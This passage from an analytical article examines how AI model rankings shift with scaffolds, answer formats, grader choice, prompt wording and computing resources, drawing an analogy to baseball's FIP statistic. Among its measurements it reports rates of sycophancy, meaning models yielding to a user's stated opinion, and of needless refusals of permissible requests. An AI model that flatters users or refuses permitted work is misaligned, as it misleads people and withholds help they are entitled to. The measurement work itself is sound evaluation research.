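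Messing had a fifth wording that mistakenly omitted the request for a letter, and many of the responses ran too long and were cut off. He excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong, the prompt share would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. One badly written prompt and a strict grader can make models look far more sensitive to wording than they are.

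### Multiple choice or a written answer?

Gringras's study of safety benchmarks includes the most thorough comparison of answer formats. He gave five models 220 questions in matching multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Each model answered every version directly and again through a simple scaffold that collected three answers to the full question, for 4,400 answers in all. The scaffold made little difference here, so the figures below combine direct and scaffolded answers.

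| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Average change, in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | +2.9 to +32.9 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | +3.3 to +9.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | −7.0 to −11.0 |

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, open-ended scores were 5.7 points higher. There was almost no difference on ten questions about AI, but ten questions are too few to rule out a difference.

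Removing the answer options from MMLU lowered every model's score by a similar amount, between 7 and 11 points, which is close to a pure main effect. On the sycophancy questions, switching from multiple choice to open-ended form raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 32.9, which turned a 15-point lead for GPT-5.2 into a 15-point lead for Opus.

With 70 sycophancy questions, each of those gains is uncertain by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 30. The gap may arise because the multiple-choice version shows the model the answer the user wants to hear, while in the open-ended version the model must write its own. But the grader changed along with the format, since a rule extracted the multiple-choice answers and a model graded the written ones. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between two whole procedures.

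### A scaffold that removed the answer options

He came to the format question through his main experiment, a preregistered test of six models with three scaffolds. It produced 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy questions, and a set of requests that tests whether models refuse the right ones.

Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average. Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in a scaffold that let them reason and use simple tools, and 75.0% in one that added a critic. In the map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question among copies of the model, the rate fell to 68.6%.

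Much of that fall seems to come from a change in question format. The scaffold passed the answer options on to almost none of the copies, so they were in effect answering an open-ended question. An evaluator who recorded only the new scaffold and the lower score would have missed this change. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, which recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, about 65% for DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2, and none of Llama 4's smaller loss.

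The sycophancy results show what this did to the ranking. These are the percentages of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | Reasoning and tools | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

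The five models rank in the same order in the first three columns. In map-reduce, Opus drops from first to third, and the rank correlation with the direct results is .50. The average across the five models rises by less than a point, which doesn't show that Opus and Llama 4 move in opposite directions.

The wording inside a scaffold can matter as much as its structure. In another test, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only how forcefully the instructions told the model to look for bias. Compared with asking directly, the most forceful version lowered BBQ scores by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Only GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 swapped places among the six models, since unequal losses don't change the order when the weakest models lose the most.

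### Which shares of variance matter for a ranking?

Gringras reports that, as main effects, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the type of scaffold 0.5%, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The benchmark's share is large mostly because models do well on BBQ (91% when asked directly) and badly on sycophancy (34%), a difference that does not show which model is safer.

Differences between models account for 1.5% of the variation, the interaction between model and benchmark for 1.9%, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.5%. These are the figures that matter for a ranking, and most of the remaining variation is between individual answers. The scaffold interaction isn't negligible, since it is a third as large as the differences between models. But the order of the models depended more on the choice of safety benchmark than on the choice of scaffold.

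This helps explain why the reliability of his combined safety score was only .251. The benchmarks rank the models differently on safety, so averaging their scores doesn't produce a stable order. The estimate is fragile because it rests on five models. It rises to .58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was zero before he removed faulty records. He projects a reliability of only .51 for a larger study with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks.

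One weakness is that Gringras built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models he tested. If Opus is excluded, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

### Changing the scoring rule

A change of grader can also shift one model's score much more than the others'. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before choosing an option, so a rule that takes the first answer in the response may pick up a passing remark. When Gringras took the last valid answer instead, Llama 4's BBQ score rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, and no other model's changed much. In the main study, all six models scored within seven points of one another on BBQ, so the first-answer rule would have put Llama 4 far behind for reasons unrelated to bias.

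For the benchmark on refusals, he first used a rule that looked for typical refusal phrases, then switched to the model grader he had registered. Over 11,622 responses, agreement between the two was .35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The phrase rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. For example, it showed DeepSeek softening by 14.2 points on borderline requests, while the model grader showed a change of 3.6 points in the other direction. The phrase rule also flagged information leaks in 39.3% of the scaffold's intermediate calls, compared with 4.4% for the model grader. The remaining finding, a drop in needless refusals under map-reduce, held up, with a drop of 15.3 points by one method and 13.7 by the other.

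### Do model graders agree with each other?

When a model replaces rule-based grading, scores could depend on which model is used. On ARC-Challenge, where the grader is given the correct answer, the choice hardly matters. Hua and colleagues tried graders from OpenAI and Google, and switching between them changed the score of each of the seven models tested by less than a point and left their ranking the same.

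Refusals are harder to judge. In the safety study, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on about 95% of 3,451 labels, and their chance-corrected agreement was .86. On a small sample weighted toward longer responses, GPT-5.2's agreement with the original labels was only .49.

Agreement can fall much further when there is no correct answer to check. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The rank correlation between two models averaged .52. It was .85 for sentiment and .32 for integrity.

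Their breakdown of the variance separates graders' strictness from their inconsistency. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and 32% from disagreements about particular calls. If one grader marks everything, its strictness doesn't affect the ranking, so the reliability of a single grader's ranking is 34 ÷ (34 + 32), or about .52.

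Agreement could be low even when the instructions were clearer. The lowest correlation, .23, was for a measure that required models to count specific items, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. The models counted words badly, with totals ranging from a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Using the true word count raised the correlation to .47. Ordinary software should probably do any arithmetic that grading requires.

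Earnings calls differ greatly from a typical capability benchmark, and these were inexpensive models from 2025. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer frontier models disagree less, though a substantial gap remains. The results apply best to benchmarks that ask a grader for an opinion, such as how helpful or well written a response is.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

A model grader has a prompt too, so it may reduce one kind of prompt sensitivity and introduce another. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) raise this in *JudgeSense*, in reply to Hua and colleagues. They tested 25 model graders on 880 items, and each grader judged every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. For example, if a grader's verdicts match 97% of the time under identical wording and 92% across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points.

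Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for practical importance. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when graders rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Agreement was steadier when graders chose the better of two answers.

The subtraction can make an unreliable grader look unaffected by rewording. A grader that often contradicts itself on identical wording already has low agreement, so rewording can't reduce it much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for graders that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. The comparison with a rerun in McCracken's test has the same problem.

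Ratings can change with the grading prompt while their order stays nearly the same. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two open-weight models grade attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems under three different prompts. The prompts changed the scale of the scores, but the rank correlations between prompts were all above .9. Each score was an average of 64 gradings, which removed nearly all the run-to-run noise. Rankings from a benchmark that grades each answer once would probably be less stable.

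### Which errors does averaging remove?

More data reduces only some errors. Messing examined this for AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether responses are unsafe, using 141 responses from four models, scored by three model graders. The table shows where the error in the average safety score came from and what would reduce it.

| Source of error | Share of error variance | Shrinks with more |
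|---|---|---|
| Some graders are stricter | 43.8% | Graders |
| Some responses are riskier | 20.8% | Responses |
| Graders disagree on particular responses | 16.7% | Graders or responses |
| Graders react differently to wording | 12.4% | Graders or prompts |
| Prompt wording | Under 0.5% | Prompts |
| Run-to-run noise | Under 0.5% | Any of these, or reruns |

Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, but would require nine times as many gradings. Keeping three graders and increasing to five prompts and eight reruns would cut it by only another 5%, and would require 120 times as many gradings as the original design. Averaging across graders can't remove a mistake they all share.

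The 43.8% applies to the safety score itself, not to a ranking of models. Messing's analysis has no term for graders that favor particular models. The distinction between scores and rankings also matters in Boustanifar and Mansouri's results, where averaging seven graders gave a reliability of at least .80 for rankings on ten of the 13 measures, but for the scores themselves on only five.

Collecting more data with a single grader can make confidence intervals less reliable. Messing tested this on 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. He took the average over three graders and five prompts as the true value. With 100 contests, the usual 95% confidence interval from one grader and one prompt worked reasonably well. With 2,000 contests, it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that grader's average.

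Averaging also raised the graders' agreement with individual human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders rated responses from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly. The larger gain for ratings fits the finding in *JudgeSense* that ratings are less stable than choices.

Developers can exploit the remaining error. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Messing estimated how much luck alone would raise the top score among 27 equally good variants, assuming about 3,500 votes or gradings for each. It would add 41 points on the Arena's rating scale with one grader and one prompt, 10 with human voting, and 7 with results averaged over three graders and five prompts.

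## Do model rankings persist when the scaffold changes?

Model rankings usually persist across scaffolds when the models differ widely in ability, but often change when the models are close. The most thorough evidence is Hardy and colleagues' analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and that analysis is also the nearest existing equivalent of McCracken's test. They estimated how well model rankings on nine benchmarks would repeat from one scaffold to another, much as McCracken measured how well four parts of a pitcher's record repeated from one season to the next.

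### What the leaderboard recorded

The leaderboard contains 29,923 runs, each scored as a pass or a failure, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks. The tasks include reproducing the results of scientific papers (CORE-Bench Hard), running errands on live websites (Online-Mind2Web) and answering questions that require browsing and reading files (GAIA).

Most of the benchmarks were run with a general-purpose scaffold and one or two scaffolds built for that benchmark. In the main general-purpose scaffold, HAL Generalist, the model takes every action by writing Python code, according to Gundlach and colleagues, who studied the same leaderboard. HAL Generalist appears on eight of the nine benchmarks, and nine models ran on all nine benchmarks. These overlaps connect the benchmarks, but the data cover only 287 of the 1,134 possible combinations of the 54 models with the 21 benchmark-scaffold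 pairings.

### From passes and failures to a reliability

For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues treated the log odds of passing a task as a sum:

log odds = average + task + model + scaffold + (task by model) + (task by scaffold) + (model by scaffold)

Their Bayesian analysis estimates how much each term varies. It also includes a fixed variance of 3.29 (π² ÷ 3) for the chance in a single pass or fail. If M is the variance between models, MS the interaction between model and scaffold, and TM the interaction between task and model, the reliability of a model ranking made in one scaffold with *n* tasks is:

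M ÷ (M + MS + (TM + 3.29) ÷ *n*)

The formula omits the main effects of scaffolds and tasks because they cancel out when every model faces the same conditions. Adding tasks shrinks only the last term. When we rank systems instead of models, the scaffold's main effect and MS count as signal.

The table gives the median estimates.

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Pairs tested | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
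|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | .972 | .841 | .892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | .975 | .811 | .840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | .987 | .628 | .683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | .944 | .572 | .669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | .993 | .543 | .552 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | .994 | .375 | .377 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | .990 | .318 | .325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | .935 | .182 | .210 |
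| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | .974 | .148 | .153 |

A company choosing a finished agent could trust the system rankings on any of these benchmarks, provided its own tasks were similar. But a company building its own agent would learn little from GAIA or Online-Mind2Web about which model to use.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the results from two scaffolds would agree if both ran the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from .151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval .004 to .577) to .852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval .631 to .947). These intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is probably real. Most of the benchmarks in between are hard to tell apart.

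The two figures happen to be close to the correlations McCracken found for BABIP (.153) and strikeouts (.792), but the two low correlations have different causes. Over one season, BABIP is mostly luck. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, which average out most of the luck in single runs, so its low correlation comes mainly from the fit between particular models and particular scaffolds.

### Why do some rankings hold up better than others?

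Low agreement could mean that changing the scaffold affects the models very differently, or that the models were nearly equal to begin with. The published variance shares show roughly which explanation is right. The table converts the typical size of each effect into percentage points for a model that scores near 50%.

| Benchmark | Typical difference of a model from the average | Typical effect of fit between model and scaffold |
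|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 27 points | 11 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 7 points | 13 points |

The fit between model and scaffold matters about as much on CORE-Bench Hard as on Online-Mind2Web. But the models differ far more on CORE-Bench Hard, so an effect of the same size rarely changes their order. The low figure for Online-Mind2Web therefore depends as much on the 13 models tested as on the benchmark's tasks. A set of models with a wider range of ability might have produced a stable ranking there.

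For the same reason, the nine benchmarks can't be treated as parts of one record, as a pitcher's strikeouts and balls in play can. McCracken used the same 60 pitchers for all four of his rates, but the leaderboard has a different set of models and scaffolds on almost every benchmark. The contrast could therefore come from the tasks, the models or the scaffolds.

### How firm are the estimates?

Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, so there is little data on how scaffolds vary. USACO is the extreme case, with only one model run in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues tried several statistical methods, and two conventional ones gave opposite results for this benchmark. One attributed 6.2% of the variance to differences between models and none to the interaction between models and scaffolds, which would mean that the ranking persists perfectly. The other attributed none to differences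 between models and 10.3% to the interaction, which would mean that the ranking doesn't persist at all. The Bayesian figure of .375 lies between them, but it must depend heavily on the method's starting assumptions.

SciCode's high reliability depends partly on the log-odds scale. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, and that scale stretches small differences near zero. On the percentage scale, the published shares imply a reliability of about .43 for SciCode, compared with .72 for CORE-Bench Hard. Leaderboards publish percentages, so these figures are closer to what their readers see.

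The scaffolds aren't a random sample either. Developers often build a scaffold along with the benchmark it runs on, and Hardy and colleagues say their data can't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

### More tasks, more scaffolds or more benchmarks?

Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking most on τ-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks, and there only by .097. On six of the nine benchmarks, the gain would be less than .03. Additional scaffolds would raise reliability much more, because averaging over *k* scaffolds divides the interaction MS by *k*. With unlimited tasks and four scaffolds, the same formula gives a reliability of .66 instead of .33 for GAIA, and .42 instead of .15 for Online-Mind2Web.

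Using more benchmarks also helps to rank models on agentic work in general. Hardy and colleagues analyzed all nine benchmarks together and projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks across them, instead of taking them all from one, would raise reliability from about .44 to .75. They estimated that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about .71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs.

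Most of the error that remains after this pooling comes from scaffolds. The estimates imply that more than half of it arises because some models suit a given scaffold better than others do, and this carries over from one benchmark to another. Running more benchmarks in the same scaffold therefore can't remove that part. Adding a second scaffold would raise the .75 to a little over .8.

The gain from pooling depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard. When Hardy and colleagues left out each benchmark in turn, reliability fell most without this one, mainly because the models' results differed widely under a single scaffold, CORE-Agent.

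### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues examined the accuracy and cost of 18 models on the same leaderboard. In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialized one let a model reach the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that progress in AI cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of progress.

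The specialized scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific research, but on GAIA it helped some models and hurt others. The rank correlation between the two GAIA scaffolds, calculated by comparing pairs of models, was only .17. This means that about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

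Their rank correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, was negative on CORE-Bench Hard. This can be consistent with the high agreement (.852) that Hardy and colleagues found there. Claude Code seems to have run only Claude models on this benchmark, so the correlation would compare a few related models of similar ability, whereas the .852 reflects all 34 models and three scaffolds.

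Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. Their initial regression predicted a system's score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost, and it explained 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

This comparison favors scaffolds because it holds the cost of a run constant. That cost depends on how much text the model processes and on the price its developer charges, which tends to be higher for stronger models. If model A is better than model B and five times as expensive, the regression attributes much of A's advantage to its price rather than to the model itself. The result therefore shows only whether scaffolds or models differ more in performance for the money. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as a finding about price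 and performance in their summary, but they drop the qualification elsewhere.

The design also favors scaffolds because most of them ran on only one benchmark. The estimated effect of such a scaffold can match its results on that benchmark exactly, whereas a model's effect has to be one average across all the benchmarks it ran on.

Hardy and colleagues didn't control for price, and in their joint analysis scaffolds and models are nearly tied. Scaffolds account for 4.0% of the variance and models for 3.2%, and each has about a 50% probability of being the larger. The scaffold estimate is also much less certain. Adding benchmark-specific effects raises the shares to 7.1% for scaffolds and 4.7% for models, but a conventional version of the same analysis reverses the order, with 4.6% for scaffolds and 5.3% for models. The leaderboard data are therefore not enough to determine which matters more.

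Even if scaffolds mattered more on average, that alone wouldn't reorder the models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results from the leaderboard's version of SWE-bench in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22. But OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the drop wasn't the same for every model.

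### How can scaffold type explain only 0.5%?

In the safety study by Gringras, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance, which seems inconsistent with a loss of 34 points. The difference is partly due to the type of task. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about social bias in one reply, so tools and memory add little. To fix a bug in a large program, it has to find the right files, edit them and run tests, and it can't do any of this without a scaffold.

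The 0.5% is also an average effect, which hides changes in opposite directions, like those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 on the sycophancy questions. It is a share of the variance in single answers, and because most of that variance comes from the questions and from chance, almost any effect looks small by this measure. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the average effect of scaffolds is only 4.0%, even though changing the scaffold can halve a model's score.

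For rankings, the interaction between model and scaffold matters more. In the safety study, it was a third as large as the differences among models. On the leaderboard, the part of the interaction that carries over between benchmarks is about a quarter as large as those differences (0.8% compared with 3.2%). The two studies used different scales, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but they don't conflict.

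On the leaderboard, the fit between model and scaffold also varies by benchmark. With that variation included, the fit accounts for 2.4% of the variance, about half as much as the 4.7% from differences among models on a single benchmark. A ranking from one agentic benchmark is therefore less reliable than a ranking averaged over several.

Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that tasks interact more strongly with scaffolds than with models. A model might score 50% with either of two scaffolds but solve quite different tasks with each, which would matter to anyone who needs an agent for one kind of work.

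### Experiments that fill the whole grid

Several teams avoided the leaderboard's gaps in 2026 by running every model in every scaffold, though with only a few of each.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Their minimal scaffold had no way to retry a failed action or check the model's work. The improved one added retries and selected more carefully what the model sees. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the average percentage of bugs fixed.

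| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model comes first in each column. Zhang and colleagues calculated that scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. They also found that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. They conclude that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

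Their choice of models largely guaranteed a high ratio. They picked these three because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and they compared a deliberately bare scaffold with an elaborate one. The main effect of the scaffold accounts for almost 88% of the variation among the nine scores, and it can't change the models' ranking. Differences between the models' averages account for 3%, and the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for the other 9%.

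The six reversals in nine comparisons are also not far above the 4.5 expected on average if each scaffold ranked the models at random. Each score varies by perhaps two or three points from run to run, and most of the gaps between models are smaller than that. The experiment shows that a leaderboard can't rank three nearly equal models, whether the cause is the scaffold or luck. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the 7.8 applies elsewhere.

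*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reached the opposite result with models that were presumably further apart. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long tasks in AI research and development. The models ran in Claude Code, in their own developers' scaffolds, and in the open-source OpenCode. They ranked in the same order in every scaffold, both on their best of three attempts and on their average. Changing the scaffold moved the best-of-three scores by at most .035 on a scale from 0 to 1. It affected consistency more, and Kimi's average was .055 higher in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code.

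These were all mature coding scaffolds, which may be why they made so little difference. Opus had only two distinct scaffolds, because the shared scaffold and its developer's own were both Claude Code. The best scaffold for a given model also varied by task type.

The nonprofit evaluator METR found equally small differences between good scaffolds. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial products with METR's own simpler scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, which is a tie. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%, which leans toward METR's scaffold but isn't statistically significant.

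Codex and Claude Code are mostly for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user to do that. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though no one was there to reply. METR also mentions preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best. If those results hold up, comparing the two models in only one of these scaffolds would favor one of them.

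### Does the interaction fade as models improve?

Stronger models may depend less on their scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, collected the scores that developers had reported for the same model in different scaffolds on fixing software bugs. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the narrower range, because in log odds the range for Opus is less than a third as wide as the range for Sonnet. But the survey had only three scaffolds for the Opus models, and the weakest scaffolds may have fallen out of use by the time those models came out.

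In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested this expectation. He registered his predictions in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting.

Starace predicted that the most capable models would be least sensitive to the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model, and 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions, it was 20 points for Haiku and 14 for Opus. But a software defect had caused many Claude runs to fail in the two scaffolds that plan ahead. When he left those runs out, the gap for Opus on the harder questions doubled to 28 points, the largest in the study,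 compared with 6 for GPT-5.5.

The scaffold with a planner, actor and rater did better than ReAct on the harder questions with the Claude models, but not with GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scaffold's benefit therefore seems to depend more on who developed the model than on how strong the model is. If so, rankings of one developer's models would be more stable when the scaffold changes than rankings across developers, though one study with three Claude models is thin evidence.

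ReAct used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds used web search, which often came from the model's own developer. Some of the apparent effect of planning could therefore come from better search. The gap between the best and worst of three scores also somewhat exaggerates the effect of the scaffold, because chance alone would produce a gap.

Starace cites a larger study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. In that study, changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. This fits the pattern in the other experiments, since a group that large probably includes many models of very different ability.

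Small grids of models and scaffolds can mislead in either direction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the setting that selects the scaffold in a customer-service benchmark. GPT-4o's average score ranged from .400 to .667, and Claude Sonnet's from .533 to .733. But each score came from 15 tasks, so GPT-4o's range amounts to four tasks, and a single rerun could move a score by .133. The clearest result is that all three models did worst in the same scaffold, ReAct. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold had a modest effect on scores but a large one on running time and cost.

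### The computer is part of the set-up too

Two evaluators can use the same model and scaffold and still get different scores because their computers differ. A coding agent has to run the code it writes, and a test may fail because the machine runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources, more than the gap between many leading models.

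Anthropic tried six levels of resources. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), allowing up to three times the specified resources mostly prevented failures unrelated to the model's work. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before. An evaluator can treat the first effect as noise and remove it. The second is harder to classify, because a model that tends to use memory-intensive methods would gain more from a larger machine than one that writes memory-efficient code.

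Terminal-Bench's developers later used Anthropic's approach to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous limits, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Faults in the benchmark itself can shift scores even more and still leave the ranking almost intact. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, such as tests that didn't match the instructions. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new results was .958.

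## Can a scaffold-independent score be calculated, as FIP is for pitchers?

Changing the scaffold can change the ranking of closely matched models, so a score that removed the scaffold's influence would be useful. FIP does something similar for pitchers by counting only home runs, walks and strikeouts. Several research groups have calculated adjusted scores for AI models, but showing that an adjusted score is better than the original is much harder.

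FIP is worth using only if it predicts a pitcher's later results better than his ERA does. McCracken applied this standard to the idea behind FIP when he forecast ERA without using pitchers' own hit rates. The equivalent test for AI would be to calculate an adjusted score from a model's results in some scaffolds, then check whether it predicts results in a new scaffold better than the model's plain average does.

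The check has to cover many pitchers or models, because a good statistic can fail for any one of them. For example, in all three pairs of consecutive seasons from 1998 to 2001, Dave Burba's ERA predicted his ERA the following year better than his FIP did.

### Giving the scaffold its own value

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapt item response theory, which exams such as the SAT have used to give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. They split the ability of an AI system into two parts:

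log odds of success = model's ability + scaffold's ability − task's difficulty

They estimate all three from public records of which tasks each system solved. Two leaderboards rarely test the same system, but they often share models or scaffolds, so the split makes it possible to combine their results. Ge and colleagues combined four coding benchmarks this way. The table uses their estimates to calculate two models' chances of solving a task of difficulty 2.91, the average for GSO, a benchmark about making programs run faster.

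| | In Terminus 2 (−0.49) | In ForgeCode (+0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (3.33) | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 (2.70) | 33% | 64% |

Moving from Terminus 2 to ForgeCode multiplies both models' odds of success by about 3.5. The equation has no term for how well a model fits a scaffold, so it cannot predict that a new scaffold will change which of two models scores higher. The model's value is therefore independent of the scaffold by assumption, and that assumption may not fully hold.

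Ge and colleagues checked it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark's developers had run every model in Terminus 2, and other teams had submitted results from scaffolds they chose. Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities once from the Terminus 2 results alone and once from all the results, with the scaffold's value separated out. The two sets of estimates correlated at .974.

This test is weaker than it sounds because both sets include the Terminus 2 results. The data cover 38 models and 112 systems, about three scaffolds per model. If a model's results in different scaffolds were unrelated, its Terminus 2 result would still correlate at about .58 with its average over three scaffolds that included Terminus 2, since that result makes up a third of the average. By the same arithmetic, .974 corresponds to a correlation of about .92 between two separate scaffolds. Even that may be too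 high, because some models probably ran only in Terminus 2, which would make their two estimates nearly identical.

A correlation of .92 is high, but it would be far lower among models of similar ability. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a correlation of .92 implies that noise and the fit between model and scaffold contribute a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the models differed by a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same 4 points would reduce the correlation to about .18.

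The comparison is also a different test from the one FIP has to pass. The adjusted values agree closely with results from a single scaffold, which means that the adjustment changed them very little. FIP would add little to ERA if the two had a correlation of .974.

In another experiment, which came closer to a forecast, Ge and colleagues held out some systems whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicted which tasks those systems would solve. They measured accuracy as the chance that a solved task had a higher predicted probability of success than an unsolved one, which is .5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

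| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on each task | .852 | .839 |
| Model and scaffold values added together | .930 | .923 |
| Estimates made with the held-out results included | .949 | .935 |

The added values closed at least 80% of the gap between the first row and the last, but the first row ignores which model is being tested. A fair comparison would have used the model's success rate in its other scaffolds as the baseline, and Ge and colleagues don't report one. When they predict results on a new benchmark, they use the model's raw success rate as the baseline, and their method beats it by .696 to .571 on SWE-bench Pro. That gain could come entirely from predicting which tasks are hard, because the raw success rate doesn't account for task difficulty.

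They predicted the ability of 30 held-out systems on SWE-bench Verified by adding the model's value to the scaffold's. The predictions missed the systems' measured ability by 0.79 on average, and testing a system on about ten random tasks gave an equally good estimate. An error of 0.79 is the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of success, and the five best models in the combined ranking are all within 0.96 of each other.

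Some of this error must come from the scaffold values. Of the 72 scaffolds in the combined data, 46 appear only once, so their values can't be separated from luck or from an unusually good match with one model. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding separate model and scaffold values may stop working as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds.

A more basic limit is that this method helps only when the data have gaps, for example when one model ran mostly in good scaffolds and another in bad ones. If every model attempted every task in every scaffold, the equation would rank the models by their number of successes, as a plain average would. FIP improves even on a complete record, because it excludes part of that record.

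### Does an adjusted score predict other benchmarks better?

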